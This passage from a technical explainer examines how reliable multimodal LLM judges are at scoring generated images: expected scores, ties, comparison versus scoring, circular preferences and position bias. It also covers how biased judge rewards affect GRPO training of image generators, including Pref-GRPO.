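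The number of annotators can't explain most of the 4.5-fold narrowing of the intervals. Averaging three independent labels divides their random error by the square root of 3, or about 1.7. So even if label noise had caused all of the original width, three annotators would have made the intervals only 1.7 times narrower. Making them 4.5 times narrower would take about 20 annotators. This calculation assumes that individual annotators were equally reliable on both datasets, which nobody has checked.

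Phi-4's results on Polaris support the same conclusion. Even with clean labels, Phi-4 couldn't score the captions well. On 924 of them, its intervals were 3.60 points wide, wider than on the older benchmark, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with people's scores.

Polaris also suits LLaVA-Critic. The reported accuracies imply that at least 47% of the captions have the lowest human score, and the judge matched the human score on 99.6% of those. It was much less accurate on the rest. For example, of the captions that people gave a 2, it gave 13% a 2 and 74% a 1. The average interval is therefore narrow in large part because so many of the captions are plainly bad.

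The task, the labels and the mix of scores all changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 3.05 points comes from single annotators. Having several people rescore the original answers would show this.

### Reading a finer score from the probabilities

Just before a judge prints its score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, the unit of text that a model produces. The printed score is normally the most probable number. Multiplying every number by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected score:

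expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5).

Take two of the laptop pictures, A, which is right, and B, which has the pizza on the wrong side:

| Picture | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

The printed scores are tied even though A's expected score is half a point higher. The same probabilities also make the scores unstable. If the judge draws its scores at random, A beats B in 48% of runs, they tie in 45%, and B wins in 7%. When a service doesn't provide the probabilities, a developer can estimate the expected score by running the judge many times and averaging the results.

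Expected scores remove the coarse steps, but they don't correct an offset or undo compression.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much this helps. Their four judges read only text and had to identify the better of two answers, either by scoring them or by choosing directly. The expected value was more accurate than the printed value in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test set. The table shows two of the judges scoring one answer at a time from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. "Spread" is the average standard deviation of the judge's score distribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

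| Judge | Written reasoning first | Accuracy, printed score | Accuracy, expected score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 0.060 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected scores picked the right answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half right, so breaking these ties raises accuracy on them from 50% to 72%, which adds 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 of the 4.0 points in the table. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

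### Why very confident judges gain less

If a judge puts 99% of its probability on 4, the expected score must be between 3.97 and 4.01, so it adds almost nothing to the printed score. Written reasoning tends to concentrate a text judge's probability on one score in this way. Once the judge has written that an answer is mostly correct, the score follows from that text, and the uncertainty is now in which reasoning it happened to write. In the table above, reasoning narrows the spread for both judges and roughly halves the gain from using expected scores.

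Image judges may not behave the same way. When Kumar and colleagues prompted LLaVA-Critic to analyze the picture before scoring, the share of its scores that had more than 99% probability fell from 51% to 26%. For Gemini, that share was 83%, so its expected scores would usually be very close to its printed ones.

Gemini nevertheless had the narrowest intervals. The researchers attribute this to the information that even tiny probabilities carry on a logarithmic scale. When Gemini gives a 4, its second most likely score may be 5 or 3, and their neural network can learn from human scores how those cases differ. Gemini's scores also correlated best with people's, which would narrow its intervals anyway.

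### Numbers, words and finer scales

Using a finer scale to reduce ties did not improve accuracy when Wang and colleagues tried 99 levels instead of 9. For Llama, ties between printed scores fell from 35% of pairs to 24%, but accuracy stayed at about 72%. For GPT-4o, ties rose from 17% to 20% and accuracy fell by more than two points. More levels don't help if the judge keeps printing the same few numbers. The expected scores did about as well with 9 levels as with 99, or slightly better.

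Another idea is to replace numbers with words. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on generated images, using 15 vision-language judges that are now several generations old. The judges picked which of two images matched the prompt, and a tie counted as wrong. Some of the small models tied on around 80% of pairs, so average accuracy could fall well below 50%.

Accuracy averaged 32.3% on a 0 to 5 scale, 37.6% on 0 to 10 and 32.3% on 0 to 100. Five verbal levels, from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding", gave 35.6%, and ten gave 31.7%. The 0 to 10 scale was the most accurate in this table, although the abstract says that judges are generally more accurate with words. The four proprietary judges averaged 63% on the 0 to 10 scale and 56% with the five verbal levels. The open models did about equally well with either.

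One judge, InternVL-Chat-V1.5, distorts these averages. It scored 27.6% with numbers from 0 to 5 but 75.8% with numbers from 0 to 10. It saw both images together, and in a separate test of image order, its accuracy was 75.8% when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Its high score on the 0 to 10 scale therefore depended on a favorable order. Without this judge, the averages are 32.6% for 0 to 5, 34.9% for 0 to 10 and 32.9% for five words, which leaves little reason to prefer either words or numbers.

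Explaining the score scale to judges barely changes their reliability. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, gave three newer judges a description in their prompts of what the scores from 1 to 10 mean. The paper's overall reliability measure, which runs from 0 to 1, went from 0.612 to 0.609 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.674 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.647 to 0.631 for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

### Scores that move when they shouldn't

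That measure comes from a larger test of 26 judges on 1,804 examples. Lee and colleagues had each judge score an answer, changed something that should not affect the answer's quality, and had the judge score it again. To measure stability, they divided the change in score by the largest possible change and subtracted the result from 1, so a judge whose scores never change gets 1.

| Harmless change | Average stability |
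|---|---|
| Attaching an unrelated picture to a text-only question | 0.905 |
| Writing words from the question onto the picture | 0.874 |
| Adding a detailed caption to the question | 0.856 |
| Altering the picture without changing its meaning | 0.835 |

A stability of 0.835 means an average shift of about 1.2 points for an answer that first got 8 out of 10. Only part of that shift comes from the altered picture, because many judges also give different scores when nothing changes. The average variance between runs was 0.8, which implies that two runs on the same input differ by roughly one point.

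Some judges' scores vary little enough between identical runs to distinguish that variation from the effect of altering the picture. LLaVA-Critic-7B gave the same scores on every run, but altering the picture still moved a score of 8 by about 0.9 points on average. For Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, the shift was about 1.1 points, compared with perhaps half a point between identical runs.

Compressed scores can look stable in such a test, since a judge that gives every answer a 7 would get a perfect result. LLaVA-Critic-72B was the most stable judge under every change except the added caption, where it came third, but its scores also varied only about half as much between answers as Gemini 3 Pro's.

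The same judges often lowered their scores too little when the picture no longer matched the answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the picture with a black image, scores fell by only 29% of the possible amount on average, or from 8 to about 6. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 91% and GPT-5.1's by 19%. When they used an unrelated picture instead, scores fell by 52% on average. A high score from many of these judges is therefore weak evidence that the answer fits the picture.

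In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a picture that the judge has been told to ignore. They gave 13 judges 200 sentences, each with a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" that can be literal or figurative, and asked them to choose one of four labels for how the sentence used the phrase. Adding a picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%.

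The judges always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Deleting the instruction to ignore the picture, while leaving the picture in place, changed 11.6% of labels, so sensitivity to wording explains at most some of the changes. The content of the picture had surprisingly little effect. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went in the direction of the meaning shown.

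The label changes barely affected average accuracy. Agreement with the human majority was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one, because about as many labels became wrong as became right. The labels were categories, not numeric scores, and both pictures had some connection to the phrase, so these percentages don't carry over directly to judges that score images.

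### A judge with steady scores

A judge's numeric scores can be stable across runs. *OpenVAM* (Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts where people will look in a picture and explains why. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation. Across three runs on the same explanations, the rank correlations between runs were 0.93 to 0.95. Individual scores moved by only about 0.02, while the tested models' average scores ranged from about 0.54 to 0.76.

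This judge's task was easier than scoring generated images because the reference showed what a good explanation should contain. The judge was also less steady when the wording of its instructions changed, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between three versions of the prompt.

Some pairs of items can still switch order despite these high correlations. The researchers also report Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Ignoring ties, their figures imply that repeating the prompt reversed about one pair in ten and rewording it reversed between 15% and 20%. The reversed pairs are probably the close ones, and candidates for a single prompt are often close.

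## Is a comparison more reliable than a score?

Comparisons usually match human judgments more often than scores do, especially when the judge is a small model not specially trained to score. But the best-known results overstate this advantage, because the usual tests count a tie as an error and only scores can tie. For the judge with the most detailed published figures, giving tied scores half credit removes nearly half of a 25-point advantage.

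### The case for each format

Scores from separate calls are comparable only if the judge is equally strict each time. In a comparison, the judge applies the same standard to both pictures, so it doesn't need a stable internal scale. It can also look for differences directly. Pictures A and D of the laptop and the pizza both match the prompt and might both get a 4, but the blur in D is easy to see next to a sharp picture.

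Comparing pictures in pairs also creates problems that scoring them one at a time avoids. The order of the pictures can affect the verdict. A judge that has to name a winner will name one even when the pictures are equally good, whereas equal pictures can get equal scores. Verdicts can also run in a circle, with E beating F, F beating G and G beating E, while scores always form a ranking.

### What GenArena found

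GenArena (Li and colleagues, February 2026) makes the strongest claim for comparisons. The study had three open models judge the same pairs by scoring and by comparison, and measured how often each model agreed with people. It also tested a version of UnifiedReward built on one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy with scores, then with comparisons.

| Judge | Image generation, GenAI-Bench | Image editing, GenAI-Bench | Image editing, EditScore-Bench | Video, GenAI-Bench | Video, VideoGen-RewardBench |
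|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1 → 60.5 | 73.4 → 83.9 | 58.3 → 83.7 | 62.0 → 73.3 | 57.0 → 61.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 48.2 → 54.7 | 73.2 → 81.3 | 68.3 → 87.2 | 63.0 → 76.6 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.7 → 61.9 | 66.4 → 83.1 | 53.4 → 75.0 | – | – |
| UnifiedReward (8B) | 64.2 → 67.0 | 81.5 → 82.5 | 75.0 → 73.3 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 73.6 → 78.8 |

The three untrained judges improved with comparison in all 12 tests, by 4.5 to 25.4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that comparison lets small open models outperform the best proprietary ones, since GLM's 87.2% on EditScore-Bench is well above GPT-5's 75.5%. However, they report only scoring results for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 (70.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.2%). These models might also have done better with comparison, so the results don't show that the open models are better judges.

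Comparisons were also more stable across repeated runs. Qwen3-VL-8B judged each pair of images five times in each format, and the researchers converted its scores into a win for one image or a tie. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Test set | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
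| GenAI-Bench | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| EditScore-Bench | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| ImgEdit | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| GEdit-Bench | 0.52 | 0.66 |

If each image wins equally often and ties are as common as in the accuracy test, these values mean that two runs on EditScore-Bench disagree on roughly 28% of pairs when the judge scores images and 15% when it compares them. Part of the gap again comes from ties, because this measure counts a change from a win to a tie as a full disagreement. The test also can't detect position bias, because every run repeats the same input and a judge that always picks the image in the same position would look perfectly stable.

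### The correlation with human rankings

Li and colleagues ranked seven image editors and checked the rankings against people's votes on the public site LMArena. The ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ranking, while the ranking from scores had a correlation of 0.36.

These two figures come from different judges as well as different formats. Qwen3-VL-8B made the comparisons, while GPT-4.1 gave the scores, and the researchers took six of the seven scores from other papers. With so few editors, a single score can also change the correlation substantially. Nano Banana ranks first on LMArena but scored only 7.10 out of 10, behind three editors with scores between 7.24 and 7.56. Half a point more would have put it first and raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.61.

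A ranking can also agree well with people when many of the verdicts behind it don't. GenArena's public leaderboard uses a larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, and its ranking for basic edits correlates at 0.87 with LMArena's. In a separate test, the same judge agreed with people on only 68.0% of individual pairs. Averaging over nearly 2,000 prompts removes much of the random error from the ranking, but not from a single verdict. The 8B judge agreed with people on 63.6% of pairs in that test, 20 points below its result on EditScore-Bench, so its accuracy depends heavily on which pairs it compares.

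### Recounting the ties

For Qwen3-VL-8B on EditScore-Bench, Li and colleagues break down the results from scores. The judge scored the better image higher in 58.3% of pairs, gave both images the same score in 23.5%, and scored the worse image higher in 18.2%. They count the ties as failures, so the error rate is 41.7%. A forced comparison can't end in a tie, and even a coin toss would get half of the tied pairs right. Splitting the ties evenly gives

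58.3% + 23.5% / 2 = 70.05%.

The gain from comparing falls from 25.4 points to 13.7, which is 54% of the original figure. If the judge had broken every tie correctly and kept its other verdicts, it would have reached 81.8%, still below the 83.7% it reached by comparing. Comparison must therefore also have corrected some pairs that the scores had put in the wrong order.

The proprietary judges' results on this benchmark have the same problem. *EditScore* (2025), the paper that introduced it, counts a pair as correct only if the preferred image gets the higher score. It also tests a way to improve scores that takes fewer resources, averaging four runs. This raised the overall accuracy of its own trained judges by 5 to 6 points, from 66.4% to 71.5% for the smallest and from 69.4% to 75.1% for the largest.

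The same recount is possible for *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tested whether five text judges could tell when a response made appropriate use of what was known about the user. Scores from 1 to 5 ranked 63.0% of pairs correctly, tied 35.9% and reversed about 1%. Comparisons were correct 89.0% of the time, averaged over both presentation orders. Counting half the ties as correct raises the accuracy of scoring to 81.0% and reduces the advantage of comparisons from 26 points to 8.

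### Comparisons that allow ties

Li and colleagues also let Qwen3-VL-8B call a tie when it compared two images. On pairs where people saw a clear winner, it called a tie nearly 40% of the time, and its accuracy was 54.9%. When it had to choose, its accuracy was 83.9%. They call this a laziness bias. Much of the 29-point difference again comes from counting ties as errors, since half credit for ties would raise 54.9% to about 74%. But the judge could evidently tell many of these images apart, because if its other verdicts stayed the same, it picked the right image in about three quarters of the pairs it had called ties.

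The 83.9% matches the figure for image editing on GenAI-Bench in the first table, which suggests that the pairs are the same. On that set, scoring reached 73.4%, far above the 54.9% for comparisons with ties allowed. Comparison was therefore more accurate than scoring only when the judge had to choose one of the two images.

If ties are banned, the judge has to pick a winner even when two images are equally good, and only a second call with the images in the opposite order might show that the choice was arbitrary. When ties were allowed, the judge recognized 65% of the pairs that people had called ties.

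### Order and wording

GenArena's leaderboard uses the two-order rule, but Li and colleagues don't say whether they used it in the accuracy tests too. If they used a single order, the results for comparisons could be too high or too low, depending on where the benchmarks tend to put the better image. If they used both orders and gave half credit for conflicts, undecided comparisons got partial credit while tied scores got none.

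The instructions may also have contributed to the gain. The comparison prompt lists four criteria for the judge to reason through: whether the edit follows the instruction, whether it preserves the rest of the source image, the overall quality of the edited image, and any text in it. For scores on EditScore-Bench, the judge used that benchmark's own instructions and a scale from 0 to 10. An experiment to isolate the effect of the format would use the same criteria for comparisons and scores.

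*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models as judges of image edits. It randomly swapped the order of the two images in half of the comparisons, so that a benchmark that usually puts the better image first couldn't inflate the results. All four judges agreed with people substantially more often when they compared images than when they scored them. This was true for following the instruction, visual quality and preserving the rest of the picture. Tied scores could still explain part of the difference.

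Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, gave ties half credit and found much smaller gains. Their judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received a screenshot of a news post and a reader's profile. They predicted how strongly the reader would react (arousal), how in control the reader would feel (dominance) and how pleasant the feeling would be (valence).

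| Judge | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3 → 70.1 | 70.6 → 74.6 | 75.5 → 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 → 70.6 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 76.5 → 76.5 |

Switching from scores to comparisons gained an average of 2.3 points. This small gain required about 47 comparisons per record, which the researchers combined into Elo ratings, while each direct rating used only one record. Predicting a person's reaction is a different task from judging a generated image, so image judges may gain more. But the result shows that strong proprietary judges don't always gain 10 or 20 points from comparing.

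### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a generator draws three more pictures for the laptop prompt, E, F and G, and the judge ranks them on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | E | F | G |
| Color | F | G | E |
| Sharpness | G | E | F |

A judge that prefers whichever picture is better on most criteria can make circular choices, even when each criterion gives a consistent ranking. For example, E may beat F on layout and sharpness, F may beat G on layout and color, and G may beat E on color and sharpness. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that language models' circular choices may arise in a similar way, from combining several orderings that are each consistent. GenArena's prompt could allow the same effect, because it defines a significantly better edit as one that is superior "across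 most criteria".

Position bias can also produce a circle. A judge that always picks the first picture will choose E over F, F over G, and G over E if it sees the pairs in those orders. Showing each pair in both orders turns these three verdicts into ties, but it doesn't remove the circle that comes from the criteria.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) points out that no ranking can agree with all three verdicts, since every picture loses to another one. Win rates hide this conflict because E, F and G each win one comparison and lose one, so all three have a win rate of 50%. The Bradley–Terry model also gives them equal scores, as does an Elo rating fitted in the same way. A judge that tossed a coin to compare three equally good pictures would produce the same ratings on average. If a fourth picture loses to all three, their win rates rise to 67%, and the result looks like an ordinary ranking with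 a three-way tie at the top. A developer has to check the individual verdicts to find the circle.

The usual check is to measure how often a judge's preferences form a circle, where it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which studies text judges, calculates the share of circular groups of three separately for each input, because a low average can hide a few inputs with many circles. A judge that picks at random between each pair will produce a circle in a quarter of groups on average, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

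### How common are circles?

Few measurements exist for multimodal judges, and the largest uses satellite images. In *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare images of 608 places in Tanzania and choose the place that looked wealthier. It gave a usable answer for 157,771 pairs. These answers contained 155,546 circular groups of three, in which A was judged wealthier than B, B wealthier than C, and C wealthier than A. The researchers estimate that this is about 2% of the possible maximum. By the same approximation, about 0.5% of all groups of three were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

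The final ranking, from a Bradley–Terry model, contradicted 7,483 of the verdicts (4.7%), but its correlation with wealth as measured by a household survey was only 0.56. The judge's verdicts were therefore highly consistent with one another but not especially accurate.

The rate could be much higher for pictures generated from a single prompt. Most groups of three satellite images probably contain clear differences in wealth, while pictures that one generator makes from the same prompt are often close in quality. The researchers also had to leave out the 14.5% of pairs for which GPT-4o gave no usable answer, and these may have included many of the difficult pairs.

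The rate of circular preferences was similarly low for JEV, a text judge. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), it compared all pairs of 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 groups of three (0.8%) were circular.

Circular preferences are not always a sign of a bad judge. Wang and colleagues' study of score distributions found that text judges produced more circles, but were also more accurate, when they reasoned before comparing. Human preferences can be circular too. For the video part of its benchmark, *You Only Judge Once* combined about 94,000 human comparisons of answers from 19 models into a network of preferences. It removed 22% of the links to get a ranking without circles, though its step-by-step method may have removed more than necessary. The links combine different people's choices, so a circle may simply mean that people value different things.

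### When each format has the advantage

Comparison helps most when candidates are close enough to get the same score but different enough for the judge to see which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an extreme example from text, in which a judge with a scale from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values. Two responses tied 67% of the time, and the top response shared its score with at least one other in 99% of cases. Direct comparison recovered some of the differences the scores missed.

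Order has the most influence when the candidates are very close. When JEV gave its choice a probability above 95%, swapping the two texts changed none of the 12,103 verdicts. When the probability was below 50%, which is possible because a tie was a third option, swapping changed 37% of the verdicts. This may be why comparison doesn't always help more when candidates are close. In the test by Shi and colleagues, the average gain from comparison was 2.1 points for records whose human ratings differed by one point, about the same as for all pairs.

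How much position bias a developer can accept depends on how accurate the scores are. For Qwen3-VL-8B on EditScore-Bench, comparisons have to beat the 70% accuracy of its scores. If each pair where order changes the winner counts as half right, a judge that is right on 90% of the other pairs beats 70% as long as order changes the winner in fewer than half of all pairs. If it is right on only 80% of the other pairs, the limit drops to a third. In TASTE, order changed the winner in more than half of all pairs for four of the six judges.

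Training can make scores competitive with comparisons. When scoring images on EditScore-Bench, UnifiedReward reached 75.0% accuracy, nearly 17 points above the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, and switching to comparisons lowered this to 73.3%. Comparisons were still more accurate on the other four sets, but the average gain over all five was 3.4 points, compared with 12.6 for the untrained model.

*You Only Judge Once* reports a more controlled test, in which each model was trained on the same data to score candidates either one at a time or all together. Scoring them together raised the average accuracy of Molmo2-4B from 54.0% to 64.8%, but that of Qwen3-VL-4B only from 63.0% to 65.1%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, scoring together lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks of image pairs and raised it by 7 to 9 points when the task was to find the best of four answers. Scoring candidates together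 can therefore make a trained judge more accurate, but the gain depends on the model and the number of candidates.

A judge can also learn from comparisons and still give scores. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, first trained their judge with a reward based on the Bradley–Terry formula, which increases as the gap between the better and the worse image's scores grows. This pushed the judge's scores towards the two ends of the scale. They then switched to a fixed reward for any score that differs from the other image's average score by at least a set margin in the right direction, so widening the gap further doesn't increase the reward. After training, the judge still scores each image alone.

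Scores are also the more natural choice when a developer needs to know whether an image is good enough. If every attempt at the laptop prompt fails, a judge that compares the attempts will still pick a winner. Comparison can answer the developer's question only if one of the images is a reference whose quality people have already checked. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for leaderboards, where a new generator is compared with a fixed pool of existing ones. Ten generators require 45 pairings, and an eleventh adds only ten more. The result still shows only how the new generator ranks against the pool, so if every generator in the pool puts the pizza on the wrong side, a high win rate doesn't mean the new one gets it right.

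## What happens when biased judgments are used to train a generator?

A generator trained on a judge's verdicts picks up the judge's consistent biases. Errors that vary at random from picture to picture slow learning down, but they largely cancel over thousands of prompts. A steady preference, such as one for darker pictures, pushes the generator the same way at every step. In one study, training on two reward models made pictures unnaturally dark or oversaturated while the scores kept rising. Position bias and self-preference could also do harm, but no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of either on an image generator.

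### From scores to advantages

GRPO compares each picture only with others made for the same prompt. The generator produces a group of pictures, the judge gives each one a reward, and the picture's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the generator more likely to produce that picture, and a negative one makes it less likely. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. Image generators of this kind start from random noise and refine it in a series of steps. Training assigns the finished picture's advantage to every step.

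| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0, 8.0, 8.1, 8.0 | 8.025 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 |
| 5, 5, 9, 5 | 6 | 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 |

The third picture leads by a tenth of a point in one group and by four points in the other, but the advantages are the same. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from the group.

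### Pref-GRPO: rewards from comparisons

Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *Pref-GRPO* (2025, revised 2026) that this division causes much of the damage in training on scores. Scoring models often give nearly identical scores to pictures from the same prompt, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages. The researchers call this an "illusory advantage". It makes the generator optimize for meaningless differences and magnifies any small bias in the judge.

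Their remedy is to have the judge compare every pair of pictures in the group and to use each picture's win rate as its reward. In a group of eight, a picture that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1 even when scores would be close together. GRPO then normalizes the win rates as usual.

The researchers trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight pictures per prompt. For Pref-GRPO, the judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons before it answers. The other runs used scores from UnifiedReward, HPSv2 (a predecessor of HPSv3), or the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP. UniGenBench, the researchers' own benchmark, has 600 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each picture meets specific requirements. On a sample of 400 checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of five people 83% of the time. GenEval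 is an older test of whether pictures contain the right objects, colors and positions.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores, converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| UnifiedReward-Think comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

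Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward's scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. The largest gains were in text rendering (from 34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1).

Training on scores also changed how the pictures looked. They drifted towards an unnaturally dark style with UnifiedReward and became heavily oversaturated with HPSv2, where quality began to collapse at around step 160. Both scores kept rising as this happened. This is reward hacking, in which a generator raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

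The HPSv2-trained generator also scored higher than the original on three automatic measures not used in training, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, so these measures did not reveal its dark and oversaturated styles. The evidence for those styles comes from looking at sample pictures and from the drop in its UniGenBench result.

### Is compression really the cause?

Compression alone can't produce an illusory advantage. If a judge shrinks every gap to a tenth of its proper size, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the advantages don't change. Scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 7.7, 7.9, 8.1 and 8.3.

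Wang and colleagues derive a gradient (the direction and size of the update) that contains the factor 1 / standard deviation, and conclude that its size grows as the standard deviation shrinks. But the gradient also contains each reward's distance from the mean, which shrinks too. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation gives the advantage, and the average squared advantage is 1 in any group whose rewards are not all equal.

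The harm comes from whatever does not shrink along with the differences in quality. Suppose that the true quality of the pictures has a standard deviation of 1 and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. For large groups, the correlation between advantage and quality depends on how much the judge compresses the scores:

| Size of quality differences in the scores | Correlation of advantage with quality |
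|---|---|
| Full size | 0.98 |
| One fifth | 0.71 |
| One twentieth | 0.24 |

The advantages are equally large in all three cases, so the generator takes steps of about the same size even when its information is much worse. Real judges both compress scores and make random errors, as the earlier measurements show.

A consistent bias is worse than a random error of the same size. In the group with scores of 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.0, the third picture might have scored a tenth higher because it is slightly darker. A random error would favor a different kind of picture the next time, but a judge biased toward dark pictures will favor another dark one. This consistency explains the drift in style better than compression does.

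Win rates have the same weakness because GRPO normalizes them too. If a judge ranks four equally good pictures at random, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages run from 1.34 to −1.34. In the example with one score of 8.1, converting the scores to win rates doesn't change the advantages. The third picture beats the other three, which tie, so the advantages are again 1.73 for the third picture and −0.58 for each of the others.

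Win rates limit the influence of a single unusual score. If seven pictures score close to 8 and the eighth scores 9, raw scores give the eighth an advantage close to 2.65. With win rates, if the eight pictures have a clear ranking without ties, the best one gets an advantage of 1.53, however large its lead. This would help if extreme scores often reflect a quirk of the judge, but it also discards real information about large differences.

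A simpler way to stop close groups from having too much influence is to divide by the standard deviation of all the rewards in a batch, instead of only those in the group. For the two groups in the first table, this standard deviation is 1.59. The third picture then gets an advantage of 0.05 in the close group and 1.89 in the other. Bai and colleagues used this option for two of the three image generators they trained. It reduces the weight of groups in which the judge's scores differ little, but it doesn't show whether a large difference in scores reflects a real difference between the pictures.

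### Comparisons or a different judge?

The 63.62 and 69.46 results came from different judges as well as different reward formats, since UnifiedReward gave the scores and UnifiedReward-Think made the comparisons. To isolate the effect of format, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge and converted its scores into win rates.

The conversion raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, only 12% of the total gain of 5.84. For comparison, the scores for the untrained FLUX.1-dev in the paper's two tables, 61.30 and 60.97, differ by 0.33 points. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 of the 3.25 points gained, or about a quarter.

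The researchers nevertheless call relative comparison the key to stable training, because the conversion greatly reduced the dark drift in their sample pictures. They may be right about the drift, since limiting extreme scores could reduce it even if the judge is as biased as before.

The other 5.14 points on UniGenBench came from replacing UnifiedReward with UnifiedReward-Think and letting it see both pictures. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. UnifiedReward can also compare two pictures, so a run using its comparisons would have helped separate the two effects.

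Comparing every pair also uses more judge calls, which averages out more random error. Eight pictures need 28 comparisons but only eight scores. A fairer test would score each picture three or four times and average the results.

There is therefore good evidence that Pref-GRPO works as a complete recipe, but only weak evidence that compressed scores were the problem. The gain could also come from more accurate judging, since GenArena found that some judges are more accurate when they compare pictures instead of scoring each one separately.

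### The opposite choice: a better scoring judge

Bai and colleagues (October 2026) keep scores as the reward and try to improve them. Their Thinking Reward Model, built on Qwen3.5-9B, writes a checklist for the particular picture and prompt, answers each item with yes or no, summarizes the answers and gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained it first on about 20,000 examples of generated images and 28,000 of edited ones, then on about 4,000 pairs in which one image was better.

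In the second stage, the Bradley–Terry reward at first pushed scores to the two ends of the scale, which the researchers call score polarization. This happened because the reward always increases with the gap between a pair's scores, even if the pair is already in the right order.

Normalization can keep the incentive to widen the gap strong even when the reward barely increases. With the simplest settings, widening the gap from 4 to 5 raises the reward by only about 0.01, but if the judge's responses differ only in this gap, GRPO scales the small difference in reward up to advantages of the usual size.

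The margin rule that replaced this reward removes the pressure. The judge scores each image in a pair eight times. Each score earns 1 if it is on the correct side of the other image's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the worse image averages 6.0 and the margin is half a point. Scores of 6.3, 6.7 and 9.0 for the better image then earn rewards of 0, 1 and 1, so a 9.0 earns no more than a 6.7. Once all 16 scores clear the margin, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and training on the pair no longer pushes the scores apart.

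A polarized judge could be a poor reward for a generator because it would give several good pictures a 10 without distinguishing between them. Bai and colleagues show the polarization by comparing the score distributions of the two methods. They did not train a generator on the polarized judge, so the harm to generators is plausible but untested.

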